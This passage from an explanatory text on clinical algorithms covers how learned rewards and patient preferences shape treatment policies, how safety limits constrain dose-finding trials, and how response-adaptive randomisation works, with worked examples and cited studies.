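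Tan and colleagues used the reward to train a policy for fluids and for drugs that raise blood pressure. They then checked whether patients did worse when their treatment differed more from the policy. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in this difference, adjusted for age and how ill patients were at the start.

| Reward used to train the policy | Odds of dying in hospital | Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock ended |
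|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| Survival only | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| Organ failure, lactate and survival | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| Vital signs and survival | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| None (random treatment) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 |

The reward from discharge summaries had the strongest associations with recovery and about the same association with death as the reward based on survival. The order for these outcomes was similar in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, except that differences from the random policy were associated with more deaths there.

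As with vasopressin, these associations do not show that following the policy would help. One reason for doubt is that patients whose care differed more from a random policy, which contains no medical knowledge, came out of shock about four hours sooner (last row of the table). This is probably because random doses are moderate on average, so patients who needed little treatment differed from them most. The distance between a patient's care and any policy partly reflects how much treatment the patient received, and sicker patients receive more. Tan and colleagues describe the results as associations and call for prospective testing.

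### Whose preferences the reward contains

Clinicians write discharge summaries, and nobody in this study asked patients what they thought of their treatment. The researchers also decided what each score meant. They instructed the language model to treat a move to hospice or comfort care, or a decision not to escalate treatment, as a strong reason to score a surviving patient 3. One of their measures of recovery gives hospice the same score as death in hospital, 0 out of 7.

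A woman with advanced cancer who develops sepsis might decide against more time on machines and leave for a hospice. Her course would probably score 3. If she had instead accepted a month of intensive treatment and then moved to a rehabilitation centre, it could have scored 4. The training pairs would then rank the second course higher, even if the first was what she wanted. The close agreement between the model and the clinicians does not resolve this problem, because the clinicians used the same scale.

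Better summaries would not remove a further limit. Zitovsky and colleagues point out that each patient lives through only one course of treatment, so she cannot say which of two she preferred. Comparing different patients' courses produces one reward for the whole population. That reward might reflect what people generally want, but it cannot show that the violinist cares more about numbness than the next patient does.

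### Why past decisions are a poor guide

Researchers can also infer preferences from clinicians' decisions. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it reverses the usual problem of finding the best behaviour for a given reward, and looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2017) applies the idea to individual patients. Its main premise is that clinicians try to do what is best by each patient's own values, so their decisions contain information about those values. The later journal version calls these decisions a "(noisy) surrogate for patient preferences".

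The premise that prescriptions reflect patients' values is reasonable when doctors talk to their patients and can prescribe what they think best, but it fails when doctors choose out of habit. Suppose 100 patients could take either X or Y. Half give functioning a weight of 0.2 and would do better on X, and half give it 0.7 and would do better on Y. Their doctors trained with X and prescribe it to 90 of them. An algorithm built on the premise would assign those 90 patients weights below 0.4 and keep recommending X to at least 40 people who would do better on Y. Adding records from another thousand of the same doctors' patients would make the estimates look more certain without correcting them.

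Tan and colleagues list differences in expertise and hospital protocols among the reasons that past care is often not optimal. Cost and local shortages could have the same effect. Randomised trials give the best evidence about what treatments do, but they assign treatments at random, so the assignments provide no information about anyone's values.

### Asking patients to trade

Health economists have several ways of asking people directly. In a *standard gamble*, the patient imagines choosing between living with a condition for the rest of her life and taking a treatment that would either restore full health or kill her at once. The interviewer varies the treatment's chance of success until the patient finds the two options equally good. If she would accept up to a 10% risk of death to be rid of numb fingers, living with numb fingers has a value of 0.90 for her.

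A *time trade-off* measures how much of her life a patient would give up to avoid a health problem, rather than how much risk she would accept. If ten years with numb fingers seem as good to her as eight in full health, the value of life with numb fingers is 8/10, or 0.80. These values can be used to calculate quality-adjusted life years or serve as the utilities in a dosing algorithm.

One person can give different answers to the two questions. A patient who fears any gamble will accept little risk, which makes numbness look milder than she finds it. A patient who cares little about the distant future will readily give up years at the end of her life, which makes numbness look worse than she finds it. Some people refuse to give up any life, so their answers give numbness a value of 1, the same as full health, although they dislike it.

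*Discrete choice experiments* ask for something closer to an ordinary decision. Patients see two treatments described by a few features, choose one and repeat this with different descriptions. An analyst then estimates how much each feature contributes to the choice. Suppose a month of survival is worth 0.10 and each percentage point of risk of severe numbness costs 0.03. Treatment A offers 24 months with a 10% risk, and treatment B offers 30 months with a 40% risk:

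A: 24 × 0.10 − 10 × 0.03 = 2.1

B: 30 × 0.10 − 40 × 0.03 = 1.8.

A common version of the analysis uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a 57% chance of choosing A. The ratio of the two numbers is easier to use in a consultation. Three extra months of life make up for ten points of extra risk, so B's six extra months make up for only 20 of its 30 extra points.

The method has two main weaknesses for choosing an individual's treatment. It measures preferences only for the features that the researchers included, and a dozen choices from one person provide little information about her own preferences. Analysts therefore often combine many people's answers, which produces good estimates for the group and rougher ones for each member.

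### How far patients differ

*CAPER* (2023) reports a discrete choice experiment among people with chronic low back pain. As a group, they would accept risks and inconvenience in return for less pain and more physical activity. Highly disabled patients put more weight on controlling pain and less on being active than others did. *CAPER* recommends targeting treatments to particular patients because distinct groups had different preferences.

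Researchers have also found groups of colorectal cancer patients who value the benefits and side effects of chemotherapy differently. If each point of risk lowers a treatment's score by 0.03 for half of patients and by only 0.01 for the rest, the first group prefers treatment A to treatment B by 2.1 to 1.8, while the second prefers B by 2.6 to 2.3. An analyst who used the average, 0.02, would score both treatments at 2.2 and might wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

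A patient's preferences can differ from those of most people in her group. Most highly disabled patients may give priority to pain relief, but a system that applied this priority to all of them would be wrong for anyone who would accept more pain to keep gardening.

### When preferences change

Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy. In a city, he may prefer a treatment that leaves his mind clear for studying, even if it controls his seizures less well and he cannot drive. After moving to the suburbs, where he needs a car, he may prefer the treatment that controls his seizures better, even if it makes studying harder, though his earlier preference was right at the time.

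The methods described above handle such a change differently. Lizotte and colleagues assume that a patient's weight stays the same throughout treatment, although a doctor could look up the chart again with a new weight. Zitovsky and colleagues collect answers repeatedly but treat them as measurements of one fixed preference. If the student's first answers favour clarity and his later ones favour driving, their model may estimate a preference between the two that he never had. APP-RL estimates a new preference at each stage, which fits this case better.

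But re-estimating a patient's preferences creates a problem when treatment changes them. Suppose her results are 8 for efficacy and 2 for safety. With weights of 0.2 on efficacy and 0.8 on safety, they score 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2. If months of side effects lead her to expect less and her efficacy weight rises to 0.5, the same results score 5.0. Because APP-RL adds up later results using later preferences, it could count this increase in favor of a harsh first treatment. Developers can check for this by also scoring the whole course with the patient's original weights. If the recommended treatment changes, the patient should hear about both results before she chooses.

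Another response is to recommend less firmly. *Set-Valued Dynamic Treatment Regimes for Competing Outcomes* describes a method, also prompted by CATIE, for patients whose preferences vary widely or evolve. As the title suggests, it can recommend a set of treatments instead of only one, as older methods do. The patient can then wait to choose until she has to, when she knows more about living with the drug. If the decision is reversible, a short trial may reveal more about her preferences than any questionnaire. A trial isn't an option when the harm is permanent nerve damage, so the doctor has to describe it well enough in advance, perhaps by arranging a conversation with someone who has it.

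### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Sepsis algorithms usually make decisions about sedated patients, who cannot say what they want. Doctors look for an advance directive or ask relatives what the patient would have chosen. Relatives can be wrong, and they may find it hard to separate the patient's wishes from their own. Asking them to put a number on those wishes would add false precision.

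Leaving the weight open is useful here. A daughter may not know whether her mother would give functioning a weight of 0.6 or 0.8, but she may be quite sure that her mother cared more about living independently than about having fewer symptoms. That is enough to choose Y over X. If the family's answers fall on both sides of the boundary, the cautious rule of Zitovsky and colleagues can limit the damage from a wrong guess.

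Some wishes should rule out a treatment instead of being assigned a weight. If a patient has refused mechanical ventilation, her refusal has to remove that option, just as an absolute contraindication does.

### Deciding together

Doctors can also keep preferences out of the algorithm and discuss them with the patient. In *shared decision-making*, the doctor explains the options and their likely results, the patient explains what matters to her, and they choose together, often with the help of a leaflet or program called a decision aid. Zhong and Wang cite reviews that link patients' involvement to greater satisfaction and better quality of life, and an article arguing that involvement can cut the cost of unnecessary procedures. The link with quality of life is a correlation, and patients who feel well may find it easier to take part.

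Zhong and Wang give two reasons for modelling preferences. Doctors have struggled to practise shared decision-making, partly because preferences are hard to measure, and researchers find it hard to draw conclusions from such varied conversations. The second difficulty matters less to the patient. She and her doctor can choose a treatment without measuring anything, and she can bring up her violin even though no questionnaire covers it. But a conversation takes time, and a doctor who prefers X can easily describe it more warmly than Y.

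For a few important choices, such as which cancer drug to take or whether to accept a higher dose, an algorithm is probably most useful for predicting the results of each option and showing which trade-offs would change the choice. The doctor can then ask whether the patient would give up two points of symptom control for three of functioning, explain what those points mean in daily life, and leave the decision to her. Nobody can hold that conversation every hour in intensive care. There, the patient or her family can discuss her goals and which treatments she would refuse with the doctors at the start, and again if her condition changes, and the software can choose among the remaining treatments.

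## Limiting harm while the algorithm learns

Nobody knows what a dose does to people until somebody takes it. An algorithm that learns from results therefore exposes someone to an uncertain risk, whether it chooses doses for a trial or adjusts one patient's treatment. *Safe exploration*, which clinicians practised long before statisticians formalised it, means learning about uncertain doses while keeping the risk of harm within a stated limit.

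### How clinicians limit the risk of a first dose

Investigators who give a new drug to people for the first time usually take these precautions:

- They start well below the dose they expect to work, using animal and laboratory studies as a guide.
- They treat one participant, often called a sentinel, before anyone else.
- They wait long enough for a reaction to appear before treating the next person, and again before raising the dose.
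- They raise the dose in planned steps without skipping any.
- They decide in advance which results will pause or end the trial.
- They ask an independent committee to review the results before they continue.

A trial in London in March 2006 showed what can happen without the wait between participants. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that directly stimulates immune cells called T cells. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes the trial, in which six of eight healthy men received the drug and the other two a placebo, with infusions ten minutes apart. Five of the six developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusion. Within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

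The infusions started ten minutes apart, so six of the eight had begun before the earliest headache could have appeared. If the investigators had waited two hours after each man, probably only one would have been harmed. Waiting after only the first man might not have been enough, because he had a one in four chance of receiving the placebo, in which case he would have given no warning about the drug.

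Independent review is a weak safeguard if reviewers don't ask how long a reaction would take to appear. In this trial, they had a chance to notice the problem. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), an immunologist's letter on the company's notepaper had mentioned that this kind of immune reaction was possible but called the risk low. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the ten-minute interval. The volunteers' information sheet mentioned staggered dosing, but "for practical reasons".

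A low starting dose was not enough protection either. The Royal Statistical Society cites an earlier warning that some antibodies are so selective for their human target that they have little effect in the animals used for safety tests. A dose far below the one that animals tolerated may therefore still be dangerous. The Society recommends testing such drugs on human cells, calculating the starting dose from suitable data and stating how uncertain the result is. It also wants researchers to justify every dose step and interval between participants in the protocol, and to state there how long laboratory results take. In the TGN1412 trial, staff took blood eight hours after the infusions, but an outside laboratory analysed it and the results arrived too late to help.

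A government expert group led by Gordon Duff similarly advised giving the first dose of a high-risk new drug to one person and leaving time for reactions to develop before treating anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

Staggered dosing works best against reactions that are fast and common. All six men who received TGN1412 reacted, so dosing one man first would have revealed the danger. If a drug harms one person in ten, the first person dosed will be unharmed 90% of the time. A wait of two hours or two weeks is also too short to detect a toxicity that appears after two months.

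### When to stop

In simulated trials planned for 45 participants, Lee stopped enrolment once more than four people had had a dose-limiting toxicity. This stopping rule is easy to apply, but it ignores which dose caused the toxicities. At the conventional target toxicity rate of 30%, the fifth toxicity would come after about 17 participants on average. Even if every participant took a dose with a 10% toxicity rate, the rule would end about 41% of trials early.

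An alternative is to stop only if the lowest dose is probably too toxic. The trial can then move to a lower dose after a bad result at a high one, but it may expose more people to a drug that is harmful at every dose before it stops. A safety committee can also depart from the toxicity count, as the rViscumin trial's committee did when it discounted an early toxicity.

### Escalation with overdose control

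In *escalation with overdose control* (EWOC), investigators set a limit on the risk of overdosing that they will accept at each step, such as 25%. A statistician uses the results so far to estimate how likely each dose is to be above the maximum tolerated dose. The next participants receive the highest dose for which that probability is within the limit.

Suppose the maximum tolerated dose is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 mg. With a 25% limit, the next dose is 125 mg, whereas a design that aimed for the middle of the range would give 150 mg. Lee explains the choice as the one that minimises an expected loss. If *α* is the limit, the loss is

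*α* × (mg below the maximum tolerated dose) or (1 − *α*) × (mg above it).

With a 25% limit, a milligram too much counts three times as much as a milligram too little. The expected loss is 9.4 at 125 mg and 12.5 at 150 mg.

The same idea applies to a single dose. Suppose every toxicity rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, and the highest acceptable rate is one third. After *x* toxicities among *n* participants, the chance that the true rate is above one third equals the chance of seeing at most *x* toxicities among *n* + 1 participants if the rate were exactly one third. With no toxicities in three participants, that chance is (2/3)⁴, or 0.198.

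| Result | Chance that the true rate exceeds one third | Allowed under a 25% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 toxicities in 3 participants | 0.198 | Yes |
| 1 toxicity in 3 participants | 0.593 | No |
| 1 toxicity in 6 participants | 0.263 | No |

The last row shows how caution can prevent learning. The observed toxicity rate is 17%, half the acceptable maximum, and one more participant without a toxicity would lower the probability to 0.195. But the rule bars anyone else from taking the dose, so investigators never get that result.

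An untested dose treated this way would also fail, because its chance of exceeding one third starts at 67%. Real EWOC designs avoid this by using earlier studies and a curve that links the doses, so that good results at a low dose reduce the estimated risk of the next dose. That estimate therefore depends on the curve.

### What caution costs

A limit on dose increases can also keep a trial from reaching a useful dose. In Lee's simulated trials, participants were dosed in groups of three, and the dose could rise by at most 3.5 units from one group to the next and could never fall. With 45 participants, the dose can rise at most 14 times. If the right dose is 35 units above the starting dose, the trial needs ten full increases, so it cannot reach that dose after holding the dose five times.

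This caution benefits participants but may leave future patients worse off. If the trial of the invented cancer tablet never got past the low dose, every 100 future patients would have 20 fewer tumour responses and 15 fewer dose-limiting toxicities than they would on the middle dose. Some patients would accept that trade-off and others would not, but the investigators could not offer them the choice because they would have no data on the middle dose.

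### A limit on the trial's average

EWOC limits the risk of each dosing decision, while some bandit designs limit the average risk over a whole trial. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, present one called SEEDA. It aims to benefit as many participants as possible while keeping their average toxicity below a limit with high probability. It works as follows:

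1. It gives every dose once, including the highest.
2. It fits a toxicity curve with one unknown parameter, as the continual reassessment method does.
3. It adds a safety margin and excludes doses that then appear too toxic.
4. Among the rest, it chooses the dose with the highest optimistic estimate of benefit, which favours doses that few participants have tried.
5. It updates the estimates and repeats steps 3 and 4.

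A trial can meet a limit on average toxicity while giving many participants doses whose toxicity is above that limit. If half of the participants take a dose with 10% toxicity and half take one with 60%, the average is 35%, which satisfies a 35% limit.

The simulations show the same effect in a milder form. Shen and colleagues simulated trials with 900 participants, a 35% toxicity limit and six doses with true toxicity rates of 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%. SEEDA gave 17% of the participants, about 155 people, one of the two doses above the limit. The average risk across all participants was still only about 20%, well below the 35% that the design allows on average.

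The continual reassessment method gave 63% of participants a dose above the limit. But it targets the dose with toxicity closest to 35%, which in this scenario is the dose with 45% toxicity, so the comparison partly reflects different targets. A variant of SEEDA for drugs whose benefit levels off chose the best dose in 87% of trials. Phase I cancer trials are far smaller than these, and the results do not show how well SEEDA would perform with so few participants.

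SEEDA also assumes that its curve has the right shape, and its guarantee allows a small excess over the limit. SEEDA's first step is a more immediate obstacle. Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, argue that investigators cannot use methods that start by trying every dose in turn. With six doses, the sixth participant would take the highest one regardless of how the first five had reacted.

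*SDF-Bayes* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes another design, for combinations of two drugs, that limits the average risk of toxicity across participants, so low risks early in the trial allow higher risks later. Suppose the limit is 30% and the first ten participants took combinations with an estimated risk of 10% each. The limit allows 3.3 expected toxicities among eleven participants, and the first ten account for 1.0. The eleventh can add at most one, which is less than the remaining 2.3, so the limit no longer excludes any combination. The design would normally still avoid the most toxic combinations, but only because it looks for the one most likely to be close to the target.

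The eleventh participant gains nothing from the low risks that the first ten took. A limit on her own dose is more useful to her.

### A limit on every dose

Chien and colleagues set such a limit in their design, SAFE-T, which is meant to keep the toxicity rate of *every* dose it assigns below the maximum, with high probability. The first participants take the lowest dose. After that, each participant can take only a dose that others in the same subgroup have already tried or the next one up, and only if a cautious estimate of its toxicity is below the maximum. SAFE-T first explores these doses to learn about their toxicity and later concentrates on benefit.

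Limiting the overdose risk across a whole trial requires much stronger evidence than EWOC does. Suppose investigators accept a 10% chance that any of 48 participants will receive a dose above the limit. SAFE-T divides that 10% among them, so each participant's dose can have at most about a 0.2% chance of being above the limit. In the single-dose example above, reaching that level would take 15 participants without a toxicity. SAFE-T can require fewer because its estimates also use results from other doses and the other subgroup.

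The guarantee limits the risk of toxicity at a given dose, so a participant on a permitted dose can still be harmed. With a limit of 30%, up to three in ten participants could have a toxicity without exceeding it. The guarantee holds only if the design's starting assumptions about toxicity are correct and at least the lowest dose is safe. If no dose passes the test, participants receive the lowest one, and the trial ends after this happens a set number of times.

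In simulations with 51 participants, SAFE-T gave doses above the limit less often than the comparison designs, or about as often, in 16 of 18 scenarios. The 3+3 rule was safer in some scenarios but worse at finding a good dose. A version of SAFE-T that could choose any dose in a range did less well, and in two of its four scenarios about a quarter of participants in at least one subgroup received a dose above the limit. Chien and colleagues deliberately did not generate the scenarios from the model that SAFE-T assumes, so these results are a better guide to a real trial than the theorem is.

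A trial can meet an overall toxicity limit even when one subgroup exceeds it. If women have a 50% toxicity rate at some dose and men 20%, a trial with 20 women and 80 men would show an average of 26%, which passes a 30% limit. SAFE-T addresses this by estimating the rate for each subgroup separately, but investigators have to name the subgroups in advance, so it doesn't help patients whose sensitivity has a cause that nobody has thought to record.

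### A limit on the harm that actually occurs

Patients who take the same dose can react very differently, and limiting the expected harm does not limit the worst reactions. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) instead limit the harm each patient actually experiences, which they call the realised cost. Their method chooses a dose that keeps this cost below a threshold with a stated probability.

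Suppose harm is a score with a threshold of 6. At the full dose, a patient's expected score is 5, with a standard deviation of 2. The full dose satisfies a limit on the expected score, yet if scores follow a normal distribution, about 31% of patients like her would go above 6. For a failure probability *δ*, the method requires

*g* × (5 + 2 × √(2 log(1/*δ*))) ≤ 6,

where *g* is the effect of the chosen dose as a share of the full dose's effect. If *δ* is 5%, *g* can be at most 0.61. The chance of exceeding 6 then falls below 1%, because the formula is cautious enough to cover other distributions as well. In practice the algorithm has to learn the patient's expected score and uses a pessimistic estimate of it.

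This guarantee covers each patient, but it still allows failures. If each of 40 patients has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The guarantee also adds little when investigators record toxicity only as yes or no, because keeping the chance of a "yes" below 5% is then the same as limiting the ordinary toxicity rate to 5%, which would rule out most cancer drugs.

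Dragazis and Pacchiano assume that the dose-response curve is known, that extreme scores are rare, and that expected harm and its variation both grow with the dose in the same proportion. In their tests, their method exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of decisions. A method that limited only expected harm exceeded it in 13% to 24%, but that method was not designed to meet the stricter limit. The tests used synthetic data and records of ageing batteries, with electric current standing for the dose and temperature for the harm. None of the tests used patients' data.

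### Penalties and prohibitions

A design can also discourage harm without limiting it. Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, present RiTS, a version of Thompson sampling that scores each dose as

*w* × efficacy + (1 − *w*) × safety.

RiTS does not guarantee a limit on harm, either on average or for each patient. It gives harmful doses lower scores, but enough efficacy can offset the reduction.

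Kanrar and colleagues tried the method on data from a trial of five doses of a drug for alopecia areata, which causes hair loss. Efficacy was the change in hair loss, and safety was the change in the number of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. On their scales, the third dose averaged 0.31 for efficacy and −0.11 for safety, and the highest dose averaged 0.44 and −0.30. With *w* = 0.5, the third dose scores 0.10 and the highest 0.07. With *w* = 0.7, they score 0.18 and 0.22, so the highest dose now scores higher even though its effect on lymphocytes has not changed.

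RiTS also keeps using doses that look bad. Its developers recommend giving every dose at least a 5% or 10% chance of selection so that they can estimate its effects reliably. In a 200-person trial that splits the first 24 participants equally among the doses, a 10% minimum would still assign about 18 of the other 176 to each dose, however harmful it looked. This is easier to defend in the later trials they designed RiTS for, because earlier studies have already excluded the most dangerous doses.

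In simulations with 200 participants, RiTS gave safer treatment overall than equal randomisation, which was in turn safer than Thompson sampling based only on efficacy. RiTS allocates doses well only if its developers' model of efficacy and safety is roughly right. The developers also acknowledge that the extra safety required longer trials than equal randomisation did.

An algorithm can reasonably trade efficacy against a small fall in a blood count, but some doses should be ruled out whatever their expected benefit. Suppose patients with kidney failure must not receive more than 100 mg of a drug, and a developer encodes this rule as a 50-point penalty. The best permitted dose has an expected benefit of 30 points.

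| Expected benefit of the forbidden dose | Score after the penalty | Dose the algorithm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | Permitted dose (30) |
| 90 | 40 | Forbidden dose (40) |

The patient's kidneys are the same in both rows. Only the algorithm's estimate of the benefit is higher, possibly in error. Such errors are most likely for doses that clinicians have rarely given, which usually include the forbidden ones.

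A larger penalty may not solve the problem. Suppose the algorithm loses 1,000 points only if the patient's kidneys are damaged, and it estimates a 2% chance of damage. The expected penalty is 20 points, so a forbidden dose with a benefit of 70 scores 50, and the algorithm chooses it if every permitted dose scores lower.

Prohibiting a dose removes it before the algorithm compares scores, so no estimate of benefit can bring it back. Zhao warns that limits on expected harm may be inadequate when violations are rare but severe, and suggests adding restrictions on individual actions.

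Prohibitions are most dependable when they rest on facts, such as a diagnosis or a patient's refusal of a treatment. A rule against doses with more than a 30% risk of toxicity is less dependable because it relies on an estimate. If the estimate is too low, the software can allow a dose that exceeds the limit.

### Harms outside the guarantee

The designs differ in what they promise, but each one measures only certain harms.

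| Design | What it limits | Whom the limit covers | Harm measured in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEDA | Average toxicity rate | Participants as a group | Yes-or-no toxicity |
| SAFE-T | Toxicity rate of each assigned dose | Every participant | Yes-or-no toxicity |
| Realised-cost method | Actual harm score, with a small chance of failure | Each patient | Simulated score; battery temperature |
| RiTS | Nothing; harm only lowers the score | Nobody | Simulated safety score; lymphocyte count |

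Late side effects can make a guarantee misleading even when the investigators are counting the right kind of harm. In the single-dose example, no toxicities in three participants left a 20% chance that the true rate was above one third. If half of all toxicities appear after the observation window closes, the same result leaves a 45% chance that the total rate is above one third. The dose passed the 25% limit when it should have failed, and the software cannot detect this from the data it receives.

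A limit on dose-limiting toxicity doesn't account for other harms. It would allow both doses of the invented drug, even though the drug caused 0.6 months of fatigue per patient at 40 mg and 4.8 months at 80 mg. If investigators recorded fatigue and set a separate limit of two months per patient, only 40 mg would pass. But each additional limit leaves fewer doses to choose from, and in a small trial investigators may soon be unable to show that any dose is safe on every measure. They therefore have to decide which harms need a firm limit and which to include in the score.

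### Software that doses all day

Automated insulin delivery is the most familiar example of software that adjusts doses without a clinician approving each one. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program changes how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness within hours, and no committee could review each decision in time, so the safeguards have to be in the device.

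Control-IQ, a widely used system, predicts glucose half an hour ahead and reduces or stops the background insulin if the prediction is too low. If the prediction is too high, it can give a correction dose, but only 60% of the calculated amount and at most once an hour. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a woman's glucose by 2 mmol/L and the target is 6. Her sensor reads 12, but her glucose is really 8, and the program cannot detect the error. The full calculated correction of 3 units would lower her glucose to 2, which is dangerous. The capped dose of 1.8 units would lower it to 4.4, which is still in the normal range.

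The system also needs a *fallback mode* for when it loses the sensor's signal. Control-IQ then returns to a background rate that the patient and her doctor set in advance. Stopping all insulin would be a poor fallback because people with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without it. The realised-cost method treats a dose of zero as always safe, which is wrong for insulin and for drugs that maintain a patient's blood pressure. Developers therefore need to choose a fallback for each drug and decide how long it can continue before a person has to step in.

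The International Diabetes Closed Loop trial, published in 2019, tested Control-IQ, an automated insulin system, in 168 people with type 1 diabetes for six months. The comparison group used a sensor and a pump without automated control. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

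This is good evidence that software can adjust doses safely within tight limits. It is weaker evidence for letting an algorithm experiment, because the system corrects glucose using rules its developers have already tested and does not try unusual doses to see what happens. Insulin is also an easier case than most drugs. Software that dosed a cancer drug could stay within its dose limit every day and still cause nerve damage that nobody noticed for months.

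Alarms warn people about some of the problems that the software cannot correct, such as a blocked tube or a failing sensor. But a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so if 1% of readings trigger a false alarm, the user gets nearly three false alarms a day, some of them at night. People who are woken too often start to ignore alarms or turn them off. Zhao lists this alert fatigue among the harms that an accurate model can still cause, along with automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily.

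Clinicians and patients also need to be able to override the software. In hospital, a nurse should be able to pause an infusion or switch to the fallback immediately, but a doctor should have to authorise any dose above the cap. Zhao recommends monitoring overrides, doses and patients' outcomes after launch, and reviewing or withdrawing the policy if these change substantially. If nurses keep reducing the dose for frail patients, for example, they may be responding to something the software doesn't measure.

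At home, the person wearing the pump may have her own reasons to intervene. Before a long run, she may prefer a glucose level that the software would normally correct, because she worries more about collapsing on the road than about spending an hour above the range. Control-IQ has an exercise setting that raises the target for this purpose, and she can use it without entering her reasons or assigning them a weight.

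## Deciding whether allocation may favour the better-performing treatment

After a safety limit rules out a treatment, researchers must still decide how to divide participants among the rest. Most trials use a fixed ratio throughout, usually an equal one. In *response-adaptive randomisation*, a computer still assigns treatments at random, but it shifts the odds towards the treatment or dose that has done better so far.

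### How the odds shift

In a hypothetical trial of treatments A and B, the first 20 participants are split equally. Six of ten respond to A and four of ten to B. If every response rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely at the start, there is an 80% chance that A is better. Thompson sampling would therefore assign the next participant to A with a probability of 80%. A milder rule first takes the square root of each treatment's chance of being better, which lowers the probability of assigning A to √0.8 ÷ (√0.8 + √0.2), or 67%.

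If the true response rates are 60% for A and 40% for B, giving A to 16 of the next 20 participants and B to 4 should produce 11.2 responses, compared with 10 under an equal split. If the rates are reversed, the same allocation should produce only 8.8. Twenty results are a weak basis for choosing between these possibilities, because even if both treatments had a true response rate of 50%, the first 20 participants would show a gap of at least 20 percentage points about half the time.

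Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, simulated 10,000 trials of several designs. One treatment succeeded in 25% of participants and the other in 35%. A trial was "misdirected" if it assigned more participants to the worse treatment than to the better one, by a margin of more than 10% of all participants.

| Design | Successes among 200 | Misdirected | Successes among 654 | Misdirected |
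|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 60 | 0% | 196 | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% | 220 | 4.2% |
| Square-root version | 64 | 8.5% | 215 | 1.1% |
| Fixed target for the ratio | 61 | 0.3% | 199 | 0% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 70 | 0% | 229 | 0% |

Thompson sampling achieved half of the possible gain in the smaller trial and nearly three-quarters in the larger one, but it misdirected about one in seven of the smaller trials. The design in the fourth row is much steadier but gains much less. Its target allocation ratio is √0.35 to √0.25, which puts 54% of participants on the better treatment.

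### Power and time trends

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference. For yes-or-no outcomes, an equal split does not always give the most power, although critics often object that unequal groups reduce it. If two treatments succeed in 80% and 60% of participants, the most powerful split puts only 45% of participants on the better one, because outcomes vary more when the success rate is closer to 50%, so the other group needs more participants. The square-root ratio, which Robertson and colleagues describe as giving the fewest failures for a given level of power, puts 54% on the better treatment.

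Comparing designs at equal power is fairer than comparing them at equal size, because a design that loses power needs more participants, some of whom will receive the worse treatment. *A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared designs at 80% power for treatments with success rates of 20% and 35%.

| Design | Participants needed | Number on the worse treatment | Failures |
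|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 219 | 110 | 159 |
| Fixed 2:1 odds for the better treatment | 240 | 80 | 168 |
| Adaptive, Thall and Wathen | 218 | 69 | 152 |
| Adaptive, Hu and Zhang | 210 | 90 | 150 |

Hu and Zhang's design needed nine fewer participants than equal randomisation and had nine fewer failures. Thall and Wathen's design, a version of Thompson sampling, probably looks better here than it should. Robertson and colleagues cite a 100-person example in which this type of design led to a false finding of a difference between identical treatments about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Bringing that rate down to 5% would take more participants.

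When outcomes change during a trial, favouring the better-performing treatment can make false positives more common. Suppose neither of two treatments tested in an epidemic has any effect. Of the first 100 patients, 50 take each treatment and 40% survive. Care then improves and 60% of the next 100 patients survive, but 80 of those 100 take the treatment that happened to look better. Overall, 68 of 130 patients (52%) survive on the favoured treatment and 32 of 70 (46%) on the other. In simulations that Robertson and colleagues cite, the success rate rose by 24 percentage points during a trial, and the false positive rate of one strongly adaptive design rose from 5% to almost 25%. The false positive rate for the square-root target stayed just above 5%.

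Analysts can remove this error by comparing patients only with others who enrolled in the same period, but this loses some statistical power. Limiting how far the allocation odds can move also helps.

### Eleven infants on ECMO and one on conventional care

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) passes a patient's blood through a machine that does the work of the lungs. In a trial published in 1985, doctors in Michigan used a *randomised play-the-winner* rule to assign critically ill newborns to ECMO or conventional treatment. The rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. To assign each baby, the investigators draw a ball and then return it to the urn. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other.

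The first baby received ECMO and survived, which made the odds 2 to 1 in favour of ECMO. The second received conventional treatment and died, which made them 3 to 1. Every later baby received ECMO and survived. Such a run is not surprising under this rule. The chance that the next eight babies would all receive ECMO was

3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11 = 3/11, or 27%.

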